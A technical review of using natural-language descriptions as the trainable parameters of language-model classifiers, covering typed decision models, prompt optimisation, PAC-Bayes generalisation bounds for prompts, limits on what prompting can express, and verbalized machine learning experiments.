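# Natural-language descriptions as the parameters of a language-model classifier

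## How a sentence can play the part of a classifier's weights

A classifier is a function that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. Spam filters are classifiers, and so are the functions that select which posts a platform removes or which customer complaints reach a manager. Conventionally, one classifier differs from another in a set of numbers. A training procedure compares the classifier's answers with labels people have given to examples, and adjusts the numbers until the two mostly agree.

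Large language models made it practical to build a classifier without changing the model's weights. Because the model responds to written instructions, a developer can supply a description of the decision rule with each input, and can create a new classifier by writing a new description. A program can also find the description by generating candidate wordings, scoring each one against labelled examples and keeping the best, which amounts to training with sentences in place of weights.

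A sentence can take the place of weights in the formula for a classifier, f(x; θ). Here x is the input and θ stands for the parameters, meaning everything about the function that training may change. Given examples x with correct labels y, training looks for the θ that minimizes the total loss, Σ L(f(x; θ), y), where L is a penalty for wrong answers. In conventional training, θ is a list of real numbers, the *numeric weights*. In *Verbalized Machine Learning*, Xiao, Bamler and colleagues (2024) keep the formula but make θ a sequence of words, which a language model receives together with x. The language model is a *frozen model*, meaning its own numeric weights stay the same whatever the task. A *text parameter* is a set of words that determines how a frozen model classifies and that someone can revise in light of data.

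Replacing numeric weights with a sentence changes how to search for better parameters. Numeric weights vary continuously, so the gradient shows how to change each one slightly to reduce the loss, and training repeats many of these small steps. Text is discrete, with nothing partway between "and" and "or", so a small numerical step away from a sentence usually doesn't produce another sentence. Xiao and colleagues write out the gradient for text and conclude that computing it seems infeasible. Methods for learning text therefore try whole new wordings, typically written by a language model.

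*Learning with Latent Language* (Andreas, Klein and Levine, 2017) writes the function as f(x; η, w), where w stands for the description and η for the numeric weights of the model that interprets it. The function depends on both, so the same description given to two language models defines two functions, which may disagree on some inputs.

### One rule in two forms

*Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2026) mentions a help desk that should escalate a ticket when "the customer is on the Enterprise plan and asks for a refund". The numerical version below was invented for this report to compare the two forms.

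Let p be 1 if the customer is on the Enterprise plan and 0 otherwise, and let r be 1 if the ticket asks for a refund and 0 otherwise. With a weight of +2 on each and a constant, the *bias*, of −3, the score is z = 2p + 2r − 3. The logistic function, 1/(1 + exp(−z)), turns the score into a probability, and the desk escalates the ticket when the probability exceeds 0.5, that is, exactly when z is positive. A refund request from an Enterprise customer scores +1, which gives a probability of 0.73. A ticket that meets only one of the conditions scores −1, which gives a probability of 0.27. In the text version, θ is the sentence.

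Suppose the manager now decides that either condition is enough. Replacing "and" with "or" in the text makes this change, as does raising the bias from −3 to −1 in the numerical classifier.

| Enterprise plan | Asks for a refund | Score with "and" (bias −3) | Probability | Score with "or" (bias −1) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | +1 | 0.73 | +3 | 0.95 |
| yes | no | −1 | 0.27 | +1 | 0.73 |
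| no | yes | −1 | 0.27 | +1 | 0.73 |
| no | no | −3 | 0.05 | −1 | 0.27 |

The numbers in this example are readable too, since anyone who knows how the score works can see that a bias of −3 requires both conditions and a bias of −1 only one. The two-weight model is also more precise than the sentence, because it fixes how sure the classifier is. Multiplying the weights and the bias by ten leaves every decision the same but raises a probability of 0.73 to 0.99995. A writer could add "usually" or "almost always" to the sentence, but the frozen model determines the probabilities, and nobody can work them out from the wording.

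The two-weight model has no way to obtain r. The customer's plan is probably a field in a database, but recognizing a refund request requires knowledge of language. "I'd like my money back" is a request for a refund, but "your refund page is broken" is not. A numeric classifier that works from the raw message has to hold that knowledge in its weights, so it needs a great many of them. The LAYA models, small open classifiers that Azizi and colleagues tested, have between 322 million and 421 million weights. The largest model that Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) trained on labelled examples in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* has 27 billion. Nobody can point to the weight in such a model that means "and". For readability, the relevant comparison is between a sentence and a model of this size. The sentence is easier to read, but it makes only the task-specific part of the classifier readable,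 since the frozen model that applies it may have just as many unreadable weights.

Text can be *legible*, meaning that a person can read it, without being *faithful*, meaning that it describes what the classifier actually does. The ticket sentence is always legible, but it is not faithful if the frozen model escalates every angry message from an Enterprise customer. This mismatch cannot occur in the two-weight model, because the classifier computes exactly the written formula.

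### Where the text goes

Researchers have used text as parameters in three main ways, which differ in how much of the rule the words carry.

The most direct approach is to treat the whole prompt as the parameters θ. The prompt can then contain all of the classifier's logic: the rule, its exceptions, the order in which to check things, and notes on awkward cases. Verbalized machine learning takes this approach, with one language model rewriting another's instructions after seeing its predictions.

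Another approach breaks the rule into predicates. A *predicate* is a yes/no description of an input, such as "asks for a refund", and its *denotation* is the set of yes/no answers that a model gives when it applies the predicate to inputs. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Datasets in Words*, obtain these answers by prompting a language model, code them as ones and zeros, and put a few numeric weights on top:

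logits(x) = W · ⟦φ⟧(x)

Here ⟦φ⟧(x) is the list of ones and zeros for the input x, and W is a table of numbers with one row per class and one column per predicate. The logits are raw scores, one per class, which the softmax (the many-class version of the logistic function) converts into probabilities. Zhong and colleagues give the example of the predicates "is in English" and "is sports-related", with weights −5 and 3. An English text that isn't about sports scores −5, and a sports report in another language scores 3.

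The numerical ticket model also has this form once a language model supplies p and r. The predicates state the two conditions, and the bias sets the rule that both must hold. Changing that "and" to "or" would require changing a number, and someone who read only the predicates would not know which rule applied. Still, there are few numbers: ten classes and twenty predicates need a table of 200, which fits on a page.

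The remaining option attaches text to each class separately. A *label* is the short name of a class, and a *definition* is the written rule for what belongs in it. In one example from Azizi and colleagues, the label is "billing" and the definition is "invoices, payments and refunds". For the ticket rule, "escalate" would be defined by the Enterprise condition and "hold" by something like "none of the above applies". This suits software well because a developer can rewrite a definition without changing the label that the receiving program looks for. However, a definition can conflict with the label's usual meaning. *Definition adherence* is how often predictions follow the definition when this happens. Azizi and colleagues found that several open models answer mostly from the label.

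These arrangements can be combined. Šuppa and Kopčan ask a model several questions with defined options and fit a small logistic regression to the answers, which combines definitions with numeric weights. Ordinary code can also handle part of a rule. AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026) describes a customer-support system in which the model judges how likely it is that a message requests a refund, and ordinary code decides whether the customer qualifies and caps the amount. If the ticket rule were split this way, only "asks for a refund" would remain as text. The plan check and the "and" would move into code, which gives the same result every time.

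### Getting an answer out of the model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A classifier has to return one of a few classes, so some procedure must turn these probabilities into a class.

Generating and parsing is the simplest way to get a label from the model. The model writes a reply to a prompt for a class, and a program matches the reply to one of the allowed labels. The model can also write intermediate steps before it answers, which helps on some tasks. However, every token of the reply requires another pass through the network, some replies match no label, and the method doesn't give a probability for its decision.

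Scoring the label strings avoids the reply altogether. For each label oᵢ, a program computes how probable the model finds that label as a continuation of the prompt. Azizi and colleagues average over the label's tokens, so that long names do not lose merely by being long, and then normalise across the labels:

ℓᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) log P(oᵢ | prompt),  pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

If "escalate" averaged −0.5 and "hold" −1.5 (invented values again), the classifier would return 0.73 and 0.27. A common shortcut scores only the first token at which the labels differ. Azizi and colleagues compared it with the full calculation on the same models and found that the results agreed within the margin of error. Scoring the labels is less certain to give the same answer as having the model write one. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Typed Decision Models*, cite earlier work in which a model's first-token probabilities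 favoured one option but its written answer gave another.

The newest procedure belongs to a kind of model built for it. A *typed decision model* takes an input and a question with fixed options, and returns a probability for each option without writing any text. The caller declares the options in the request, whereas a conventional classifier has its classes settled at training time. In the open models that Azizi and colleagues examined, the program inserts a marker into the input for each option. The network computes one number zᵢ at each marker, all in a single pass, and a softmax turns the numbers into probabilities:

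pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

The temperature τ controls how far apart the probabilities are. Two options whose scores differ by 1 get probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27 when τ is 1, and 0.62 and 0.38 when τ is 2. Changing τ does not change which option is more probable. Choosing τ on labelled data is one form of *calibration*, which means adjusting a classifier's probabilities to match how often it is right. Of the answers that a well-calibrated classifier gives a probability of 80%, about 80% are correct.

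TypeSafe released the first commercial typed decision model, Jev, on 15 September 2026. It can choose among named options, give a score on an ordered scale, or estimate the probability that a statement is true. Its internal design is not public, so the marker mechanism describes only the open models. OpenAI followed with an interface for the same kinds of task. According to its developer guide, *Decisions*, the interface can check conditions, select from fixed options and score against a rubric. Willison (2026, *Release*) asked it whether a photograph of pelicans contained any mammals, and it returned a probability of 0.0 with no explanation. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) reports that it runs up to ten times as fast as the same model in the company's general-purpose interface.

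The clearest gains from the typed readout are in speed and cost. Tang and Zheng reviewed 28 papers from the first days after Jev's release and found no sign that the typed readout by itself is more accurate than scoring label strings in a comparable model. They also trace the interface to older methods: classification by label probabilities, decoders that permit only valid outputs, and the yes/no models that search engines use to rerank results. Evidence from one way of reading out an answer is therefore likely to be relevant to the others, which is convenient for studying text parameters.

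### What labelled examples can change

*Fine-tuning* further adjusts a pretrained model's numeric weights using labelled examples of the task. *LoRA* is a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Both methods record what the model learns in numeric weights, so using the result requires storing and running the altered model.

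A *demonstration* is a labelled example placed in the prompt. The model infers the rule from the demonstrations each time it classifies something, so its weights don't change and nobody has to put the rule into words. Although demonstrations are text, they only give instances of the rule, so a reader has to infer it too.

*Prompt optimisation* is an automatic search for the prompt text that scores best on labelled data. In Šuppa and Kopčan's version, a language model receives the four best questions so far and the eight examples on which they do worst, and writes twenty variants. After four rounds, the method makes its final selection by scoring the best candidates on a separate set of labelled examples.

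Labelled examples are valuable partly because they contain information that the task description leaves out. An *annotation convention* is a rule that the human labellers followed but that isn't stated in the label's name. In a hate-speech dataset described by Šuppa and Kopčan, annotators also used the class "Incitement to Violence" for posts promoting in-group supremacy and hate groups. A model that applied the name literally assigned the class to 85 test posts, when the correct number was 150. Fine-tuning can fit a model to such a convention without anyone noticing it, while a search or a person can write it into a text parameter if they find the right words.

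### Earlier work

The idea of learning a description is older than the language models that now make it convenient. Andreas and colleagues gave a system four images with a common property, such as a blue shape near a yellow triangle, and asked whether a fifth image had it too. The system sampled candidate descriptions from a captioning network, kept the one that best fitted the four images, and used it to classify the fifth. It was right on 70% of test problems, compared with 64% for the best alternative that did not use descriptions as parameters, and 78% when it was given the true description. The descriptions it found rarely matched the true ones, an early sign that text can work as a parameter without accurately stating the rule. *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations* (Hancock, Bringmann and colleagues, 2018) used text to produce training data instead. Its system, BabbleLabble,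 collected explanations for individual labels, for instance that two people are married because "her husband" appears within three words of the second name. A parser turned each explanation into a small program, the programs labelled thousands of new sentences, and an ordinary numeric classifier trained on the result. Depending on the task, thirty explanations did as well as five to more than a hundred times as many plain labels. The explanations were therefore supervision, not the parameters of the final classifier. Both systems needed a purpose-built way to interpret language. Andreas and colleagues used a network trained on thousands of described problems, and BabbleLabble used a grammar of 200 rule templates. General-purpose language models removed that requirement, and from 2023 a series of prompt optimisers adopted the search over strings that Andreas and colleagues had described, with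 a ready-made interpreter in place of η.

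## Theory: how well text parameters generalise and what they can express

A prompt optimiser may score thousands of candidate sentences on the same few hundred labelled examples. Some candidates will do well by luck, and the search tends to select them. This can lead to *overfitting*, a fit to particular examples that does not carry over to new inputs. Overfitting appears as a gap between the *training error* (the share of mistakes on the examples used in the search) and the *test error* (the share of mistakes on new examples).

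A *generalisation bound* is an upper limit on this gap. With probability at least 1 − δ, the test error is no higher than the training error plus a stated amount. The user chooses δ, and with δ = 0.05 the guarantee fails for at most one training set in twenty. It holds only if the training examples are independent draws from the same source as the later inputs, so it no longer applies if a help desk's customers start writing about a new product.

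### Counting the prompts a search could return

Suppose someone writes a prompt without looking at any data and tries it on n = 1,000 labelled examples. Only the luck of the sample can mislead, and the bound on the gap is √(ln(1/δ)/2n), or 0.04 when δ = 0.05. A search needs a larger allowance because it can pick the luckiest of many prompts. The simplest way to provide one is to divide δ equally among all the prompts that the search could have returned, so that their guarantees hold together. A vocabulary of |V| tokens allows |V|^L prompts of length L, which gives the *uniform bound*:

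test error ≤ training error + √((L ln|V| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

For a 20-token prompt and a 50,000-token vocabulary, L ln|V| is 216 and ln(1/δ) is 3, so the bound on the gap between training error and error on new inputs is 0.33. A prompt that made no mistakes in training could still be wrong on about a third of new inputs.

Equal shares are wasteful, since nearly all of those strings are gibberish that nobody would expect to work. Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, use unequal ones. They apply a PAC-Bayes bound, a type of bound that starts from a *prior*, meaning a probability for each possible classifier, fixed before anyone looks at the data. Their prior P(θ) is the probability that a language model assigns to the prompt θ as a piece of text:

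test error ≤ training error + √((−ln P(θ) + ln(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1))

The term −ln P(θ) is the prompt's negative log-likelihood, which is the sum of its tokens' negative log-probabilities. It is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. A token that the language model expects with probability 0.135 adds 2 nats, whereas every token adds 10.8 nats under the uniform bound. If the 20-token prompt averages 2 nats per token, the term falls from 216 to 40 and the allowed gap falls from 0.33 to 0.16. For a string of random tokens at 10.8 nats each, the bound would not improve, and the allowed gap would be 0.34.

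To bring the gap down to 0.05, this prompt would need about 11,000 examples under the PAC-Bayes bound and 44,000 under the uniform one. Prompt length matters as much as the number of examples. With 1,000 examples and 2 nats per token, the allowed gap reaches 0.5 at about 240 tokens. At that length, even a prompt with no training errors is only guaranteed an error rate of at most 0.5, which is no better than guessing on a balanced two-class task. Searching for a moderation policy several pages long with 1,000 examples therefore gives no useful guarantee. Lightly revising an existing policy could give a much tighter bound, because the prior can be a language model that has the old policy in its context and so assigns high probability to most of the new one.

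A developer who can spare another 1,000 labelled examples can more simply test the finished prompt on them and get the 0.04 guarantee. The PAC-Bayes bound is more useful when the developer needs every example for the search. It also helps explain why searching over prompts often overfits very little, although searches scored on very small validation sets still overfit.

The same counting applies to numeric weights. If training could set each of the smallest LAYA model's 322 million weights to any 16-bit value, the uniform bound with 1,000 examples would allow a gap of about 1,300. This bound is *vacuous*, because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The ticket classifier from the previous section, with two weights and a bias, needs only 48 bits, or 33 nats. Its allowed gap is 0.13, which is smaller than the gap for the 20-token sentence. Text has an advantage in these bounds because its description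 is short, and a numeric classifier with an equally short description gets the same guarantee.

Recent work on trained weights uses their compressed length to bound generalisation error. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) freezes a base model, trains a small set of added weights, compresses them, and uses the length of the compressed file as the complexity term. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) treats the weight changes from reinforcement learning similarly, since someone with the original model needs only those changes to rebuild the trained one.

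### Bounds on real classifiers

Akinwande and colleagues tested their bound on image classifiers built on CLIP, a pretrained model that turns images and texts into vectors. Each class has its own prompt, and the classifier picks the class whose prompt vector is most similar to the image vector. The text parameter is the list of class prompts, which contains K × L tokens if there are K classes and each prompt has L tokens. Their search adds one token at a time to one class's prompt, keeping whichever token most reduces the training error. They also evaluated prompts other researchers had written by hand, including the ImageNet prompts below.

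They compare these classifiers with conventionally trained networks, for which Lotfi and colleagues had published the tightest bounds in 2022. The bounds in the last column use a prior that draws on some of the training data.

| Image dataset | Prompts: training error | Prompts: test error | Prompts: bound on test error | Trained network: bound | Trained network: bound with data-dependent prior |
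|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 0.023 | 0.028 | 0.063 | 0.582 | 0.166 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 0.142 | 0.180 | 0.266 | 0.946 | 0.444 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 0.243 | 0.256 | 0.319 | 0.930 | 0.409 |

The prompt bounds are within nine percentage points of the true test error, which is unusually close for this kind of theory. But the comparison favours prompts, because the bound penalises only the prompt's complexity and takes everything CLIP learned in pretraining as given. The datasets are also large. ImageNet has more than a million training images, while someone tuning a text classifier may have a few hundred examples.

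In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) used 150 to 300 online comments, labelled as hate speech or not, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the frozen model. Their main change was to the prior. Before measuring how probable a prompt was, they gave the language model an introduction saying that a prompt for detecting hate speech would follow. This reduced the negative log probability of "Does this input contain hate speech?" from 39.6 nats to 26.9. They also tried an introduction learned from earlier successful prompts. Their theorem permits a prior learned from data, but the examples used to learn it no longer count towards the sample size n.

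With the handwritten introduction, a search that directly minimised the bound chose the prompt "Is this hate speech?", which took 17.4 nats to encode. Its test error was 0.112, and its bound was 0.468 at 90% confidence. Without the introduction, the search found a prompt with a bound of 0.882, or 0.734 after an adjustment for the number of examples used. Madras and colleagues acknowledge that even 0.468 is too loose to be useful on its own.

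A search for accuracy alone returned a much longer question, which listed race, religion and other characteristics and mentioned intent to cause harm. It had the lowest training error, 0.087, but a test error of 0.141 and a vacuous bound of 1.63. This looks like overfitting, although the confidence intervals of all the test errors overlap. The result also points to a drawback of minimising the bound when data are scarce. "Is this hate speech?" receives a small complexity penalty because it leaves the meaning of hate speech to the frozen model. Adding exceptions and annotation conventions increases the penalty, yet they are often the reason for writing a definition.

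### What the bounds take for granted

A bound limits the gap between training and test error, but it does not show that any prompt has a low training error. On fMoW, a dataset of satellite images, Akinwande and colleagues obtained a tight bound of 59.6% on the test error, but their best prompts were still wrong on 51% of the training images and 55% of the test images.

A classifier with a better guarantee can still be less accurate. With only 20 CIFAR-10 images per class, the learned prompts had a test error of 0.138 and a bound of 0.634. A *linear probe*, a layer of numeric weights trained on CLIP's image vectors, had a test error of 0.038 and a vacuous bound of 2.591. The probe is the better choice for a developer because its error on fresh images was less than a third as high. Its vacuous bound means only that this method of proof could not certify the result.

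The bounds also assume that the frozen model did not learn from the labelled examples during pretraining. If it did, some of the fitting happened in its numeric weights, which the formula does not count. Akinwande and colleagues state this assumption but cannot check it, because CLIP's training data are not public. They cite an analysis in which CLIP's developers found that overlap with test datasets had little effect. The same concern applies to any public text benchmark old enough to be in a language model's pretraining data.

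Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, prove that better mathematics cannot, in general, remove the dependence on prompt length. (A hard prompt is one made of ordinary tokens.) They construct a model and a data source for which some prompt fits the training examples but fails on almost everything else. With 1,000 examples and a 50,000-token vocabulary, such a failure is 95% likely once prompts can be about 460 tokens long. In their model, each possible training set has its own prompt that produces the right answers for it. An ordinary language model is unlikely to behave this way, but a guarantee that covers every model has to allow for it.

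### What a prompt can make a frozen model do

The small number of prompts makes these bounds possible, but it also limits which classifiers a prompt can produce. Akinwande and colleagues showed this by randomly changing some of the CIFAR-10 training labels and searching for prompts of five tokens per class. Training and test accuracy fell together, so the prompts could not fit the false labels, although ordinary deep networks can. There are about 10^235 sets of ten five-token prompts but 10^50,000 ways to assign ten classes to 50,000 images, so prompts cannot produce most labellings. This does little harm in practice because nearly all of those labellings are arbitrary. But prompts can also fail to express a useful rule, depending on the frozen model.

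Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, study this dependence through attention, the operation by which a transformer, the standard kind of language model, combines information from different tokens. At each position, the network divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens it can draw on and adds up their contributions in those proportions. Text placed before the input takes a share a of the weight and leaves 1 − a for the input. If t is the output without the prompt, the new output is

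a·v + (1 − a)·t

where v is a vector that comes from the prompt. Suppose that one position gives "refund" a weight of 0.6 and "page" a weight of 0.2 (invented values). A prompt that takes half the attention reduces them to 0.3 and 0.1, and "refund" still counts three times as much as "page". Fine-tuning can alter that ratio by changing the weights that compute attention.

For a text prompt, this result is exact only in the first layer. The prompt shifts that layer's outputs, which can change the next layer's attention. The proof also assumes the prompt comes before the input. Petrov and colleagues leave open whether a prompt placed after it can do more.

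Experiments on small transformers tested which tasks a network can perform through *prefix-tuning*, which inserts learned vectors, not words, ahead of the input in every layer. Any text prompt is equivalent to some such prefix, so if no prefix can solve a task, no text prompt can either. One network was trained to sort digits in ascending order and then adapted to sort them in descending order. Full fine-tuning reached 85% accuracy on the new task, while prefix-tuning reached 0%. Another network was trained on four tasks at once: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one to each number, and adding two. A prefix could select any of the four with at least 90% accuracy. In a deeper network trained on the same tasks, a prefix could also combine two of them, sorting the numbers and adding one, with 93% accuracy.

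With a prefix, the deeper network reached only 1% on a task that needed a new skill, replacing each number with the count of times it appears, so that 3, 0, 0, 1 becomes 1, 2, 2, 1. In a further comparison on a four-layer network, LoRA reached 92% on the counting task and a prefix with exactly as many trainable parameters reached 0%, so the failure was not due to too few parameters. Petrov and colleagues conclude that prompts and prefixes can bring out or combine skills from pretraining but may be unable to add new ones.

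These were toy networks, and the explanation is disputed for large ones. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes substantially change the attention patterns of large language models but still perform badly, which suggests a different cause. Other theoretical work does support a limit, though. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) constructs small datasets that no learned prompt can make a fixed one-layer transformer memorise, under certain assumptions about the transformer's weights.

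*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) gives an example outside language. A network learns to predict the flips of coins whose biases are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the new task, each sequence of flips comes from one of two particular coins, chosen at random. Flips in the prompt are evidence about a single coin, so they narrow the network's estimate towards one bias and cannot make it expect either of two. Using learned vectors as the prompt improved the predictions but could not make them optimal. By analogy, a prompt can direct a classifier to a rule that pretraining has made available, which may be enough for most business rules written in ordinary concepts. A rule that depends on an unfamiliar code or a new way of comparing parts of a document is more likely to need changes to the weights.

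### Why some theorems call prompts universal

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, prove the seemingly opposite result that a single transformer of finite size can compute any computable function if it receives the right prompt. Their prompt is a program, written as instructions for a simple machine with two memory tapes, and they design the transformer's weights to execute such programs. The model writes down each step and reads this record to find the machine's current state. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, a simplified form of attention that attends only to the highest-scoring tokens, and as many written steps as the program needs.

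The theorem shows that a fixed network can in principle be a general-purpose computer, but not that a model pretrained on ordinary text will execute an English description correctly. It also depends on the model writing out intermediate steps. Qiu and colleagues cite a proof that transformers without these steps cannot determine whether a string of arbitrary length contains an odd number of ones. A typed decision model writes no steps, so the theorem does not apply to it. If a rule involves adding up a long list of charges, it is safer to do the sum in code and have the model judge only the wording.

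Hsu and Lai (2026) show in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* that a one-layer transformer with random weights, neither trained nor specially designed, can approximate any function in a broad class of continuous functions when given a suitable *soft prompt*. A soft prompt is a sequence of learned vectors used in place of words. In their construction, each vector encodes one sample point of the target function and its value there, and attention averages the values of the points near the input. Because the function is stored in the prompt's numbers, a soft prompt is closer to a set of numeric weights than to a text parameter, and its flexibility does not carry over to sentences.

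Yu and colleagues prove several limits for ordinary text prompts, some of which matter little for classification. Short prompts have little effect on very long answers, and extremely long prompts can make a model give the same answer to different inputs. The second result concerns answers longer than the input, whereas a classifier's answer is usually one label. For answers of limited length, they prove that someone who knows the inputs in advance can design a transformer that gives any desired set of answers when it receives the right prompt.

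Their more relevant result is that finding the best prompt for a given model and dataset is NP-hard, even with a single example. Unless P = NP, no efficient method can find it in every case. Practical searches may still find good prompts, as the CLIP experiments show. But a high training error at the end of a search is not enough to conclude that the frozen model is incapable of the task, because the search may have missed a better prompt.

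### When the description leaves something out

Even a very capable model cannot follow a rule that it has not received. Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026), in *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*, turn this into a lower bound on error. They consider K equally likely tasks that differ enough for no single response to suit two of them. Let d be the minimum average loss from treating two tasks alike, and let B be the amount of information about the task, in nats, that survives both the writing of the prompt and the model's interpretation of it. If users bring only these K tasks, then

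average loss ≥ d × (1 − (B + ln 2) / ln K)

whenever the right-hand side is positive. More training data or a larger model cannot reduce the loss below this level while B stays the same.

A service might have 1,000 customers who each mean something different by "urgent", but a settings page that offers only ten choices. A customer's choice conveys at most ln 10 = 2.3 nats, while identifying that customer's meaning takes ln 1,000 = 6.9, so the average loss is at least 0.57d. If each customer could write a definition, this lower bound could disappear, because even a short sentence can distinguish far more than 1,000 meanings. The capacity of language is rarely the limit in such a case. More often, the writer omits an annotation convention, or the model fails to apply part of the definition, which reduces B even though the words are in the prompt.

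Mguni and colleagues derive another lower bound from restrictions on the output. In their example, a medical system has a cap on the probability it can assign to urgent escalation. If the right probability is 0.9 and the cap is 0.7, the cap adds at least 0.12 nats of loss in each such case, however clearly the prompt describes the patient or the rule. The developer has to raise the cap to remove that loss.

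## Small experiments in which a model learns a full description from data

A learned description is easiest to judge when readers can compare it with a known true rule. Xiao and colleagues (posted 2024, published 2025) tested verbalized machine learning mostly on problems with a known rule, such as fitting a line to points or separating two clusters on a plane. Unless noted otherwise, their experiments used Llama-3 70B, an open model from 2024, with 100 training examples per task.

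### How training rewrites the text

Two language models take part, and they can be copies of the same frozen model. The *learner* applies the current description to an input and writes a prediction. The *optimiser* rewrites the description. Training begins with text that gives only the type of task, for example that the model should predict one real number from another, and then repeats four steps:

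1. A program draws a batch of ten training examples.
2. The learner receives the description θ with one input at a time and writes a prediction ŷ for each.
3. The optimiser receives the ten inputs, the predictions, the correct answers and θ. Its prompt asks it to reason about the errors and then write a better description.
4. The new text replaces θ, whether or not it is an improvement.

An *epoch* is ten steps, which together use each of the 100 examples once. Each step takes eleven calls to a language model. The optimiser also receives a record of its previous step, to keep it from changing direction too abruptly.

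Numerical training would replace step 3 with a gradient. For squared error, the gradient multiplies the error, y − ŷ, by ∂f/∂θ, the rate at which the prediction changes when θ changes slightly. The error is easy to compute, but ∂f/∂θ has no obvious meaning when θ is a sentence, because text is discrete. The optimiser therefore proposes the next θ directly, without a derivative. It doesn't need a numerical loss either. When Xiao and colleagues supplied the exact mean squared error in one regression task, training did not improve and may have got worse.

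In some related methods, one model call writes a criticism of the current description, called a *textual gradient*, and another uses it to edit the description. In linear regression, this took more calls than a direct rewrite and did slightly worse. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* that such methods often improve performance, but that the gradient analogy does not accurately explain how they behave.

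A log of linear regression by direct rewriting shows how much the process can differ from gradient descent. The true line was y = 3x + 4, and the first update gave y = 5.5x + 2.5. On the next batch the predictions were too high by 0.76 on average, but the optimiser calculated 1.45. It subtracted this amount from the intercept and also lowered the slope, which gave y = 4.2x + 1.05 and made the predictions much too low. The third update went back to y = 5.5x + 2.48, on the mistaken grounds that the correct answers rise by about 5.5, rather than 3, for each unit of x. By step 15 the line was y = 3.34x + 3.28, much closer to the true one.

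Xiao and colleagues list these written reasons among the method's advantages because they explain why each update happens. The reasons help locate where a run went wrong, but a reader has to check them against the data.

### Results on problems with known answers

The table compares learned descriptions with demonstrations, where the prompt contains all the training examples. The scores are the best of five runs, and no task includes a hint about the answer.

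| Task | Measure | Learned description | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | mean squared error | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Polynomial regression | mean squared error | 2.38 | 62.96 |
| Two blobs | test accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Two circles | test accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Chest X-rays (GPT-4o) | test accuracy | 74% | 48% |

In the polynomial regression experiment, the true curve was y = 3x² + x + 2. The first update proposed a straight line, which fitted badly, and the second replaced it with y = 2.2x² + 1.8x + 0.6. That single update changed both the form of the equation and its coefficients, whereas in conventional regression someone usually chooses the form before fitting begins.

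The method also recovered a simple symbolic rule. Each input was a list of four digits, with a zero first in one class and last in the other. The learned text stated this rule correctly and classified every test example correctly, while demonstrations reached 87.5% accuracy. On both two-dimensional classification tasks, however, demonstrations were just as accurate, so the advantage of the learned text there was that a person could read the rule.

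### A perfect rule that training made worse

In the two-blob run, training produced a readable rule but quickly made it worse. Class 1 is a cluster of points to the left of the vertical axis, and class 2 is a cluster to the right. After the first batch, the optimiser wrote a rule that separates them perfectly: if x > 0, choose class 2, and if x < 0, choose class 1.

The learner classified the whole second batch correctly with this rule. The optimiser described the rule as simple and accurate but still tried to improve it. Because class 1 points in that batch tended to have y above 8.5, it added a condition that sent any point on the left with y below 8.5 to class 2. The third batch included class 1 points with y-values of 7.1 and 7.6, which the new rule misclassified. The optimiser then raised the threshold to 9, although lowering it would have helped. It also added a threshold on the right-hand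 side that misclassified another point in the same batch.

By step 81 the description was about 600 tokens long. It had become a deep decision tree, written as a long chain of conditions such as "otherwise if y < 2.5 and x > 3.5", some of them duplicates. It made no errors on the next two batches, so an accuracy chart would show nothing wrong, but its length matters for the guarantees in the previous section. Even at only half a nat per token, the PAC-Bayes bound with 100 examples would allow a gap of about 1.2 between training and test error, so the bound is vacuous.

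Xiao and colleagues call models with text parameters "fully interpretable", though they acknowledge that this run produced a complex rule for an easy problem. Anyone can read each condition in the final text. But to predict how the rule classifies a point, a reader has to work through the conditions in order, as with any large decision tree. Nothing in the text shows that the sign of x is enough to classify the point.

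The log also shows that the learner did not always apply the text it received. Applied literally, the rule used for the fourth batch misclassifies at least five of the ten points. The learner made only three errors because it departed from the rule on several points and happened to be right. For example, it assigned (−2.417, 7.027) to class 1, although the rule required y above 9. At step 81, it justified a correct answer by stating that 2.456 is less than 2.2, though the answer did follow from another condition in the tree. The description remained readable throughout, but by the fourth batch it no longer accurately described the classifier.

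The wording of the optimiser's prompt may have caused part of the drift. The two-blob prompt included an instruction to improve the description at every step, whereas the two-circle prompt allowed the optimiser to keep a description that was working, as it did at step 41 of one run. The two tasks also differed in other ways, so this is not a controlled test of the wording. *DLPO* (2025) addresses excessive editing with a "textual learning rate", a limit on how many sentences may change in one step.

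### Adding prior knowledge as a sentence

A person who already knows something about the data can state it in a fixed sentence before the part of the description that training rewrites. For the two circles, where one class surrounds the other, Xiao and colleagues added that the decision boundary is a circle. This hint was easy to write but gave away much of the answer. The first update then proposed a circle, and later updates mostly adjusted its centre and radius. Without the hint, accuracy varied widely early in training, and the run ended with a decision tree.

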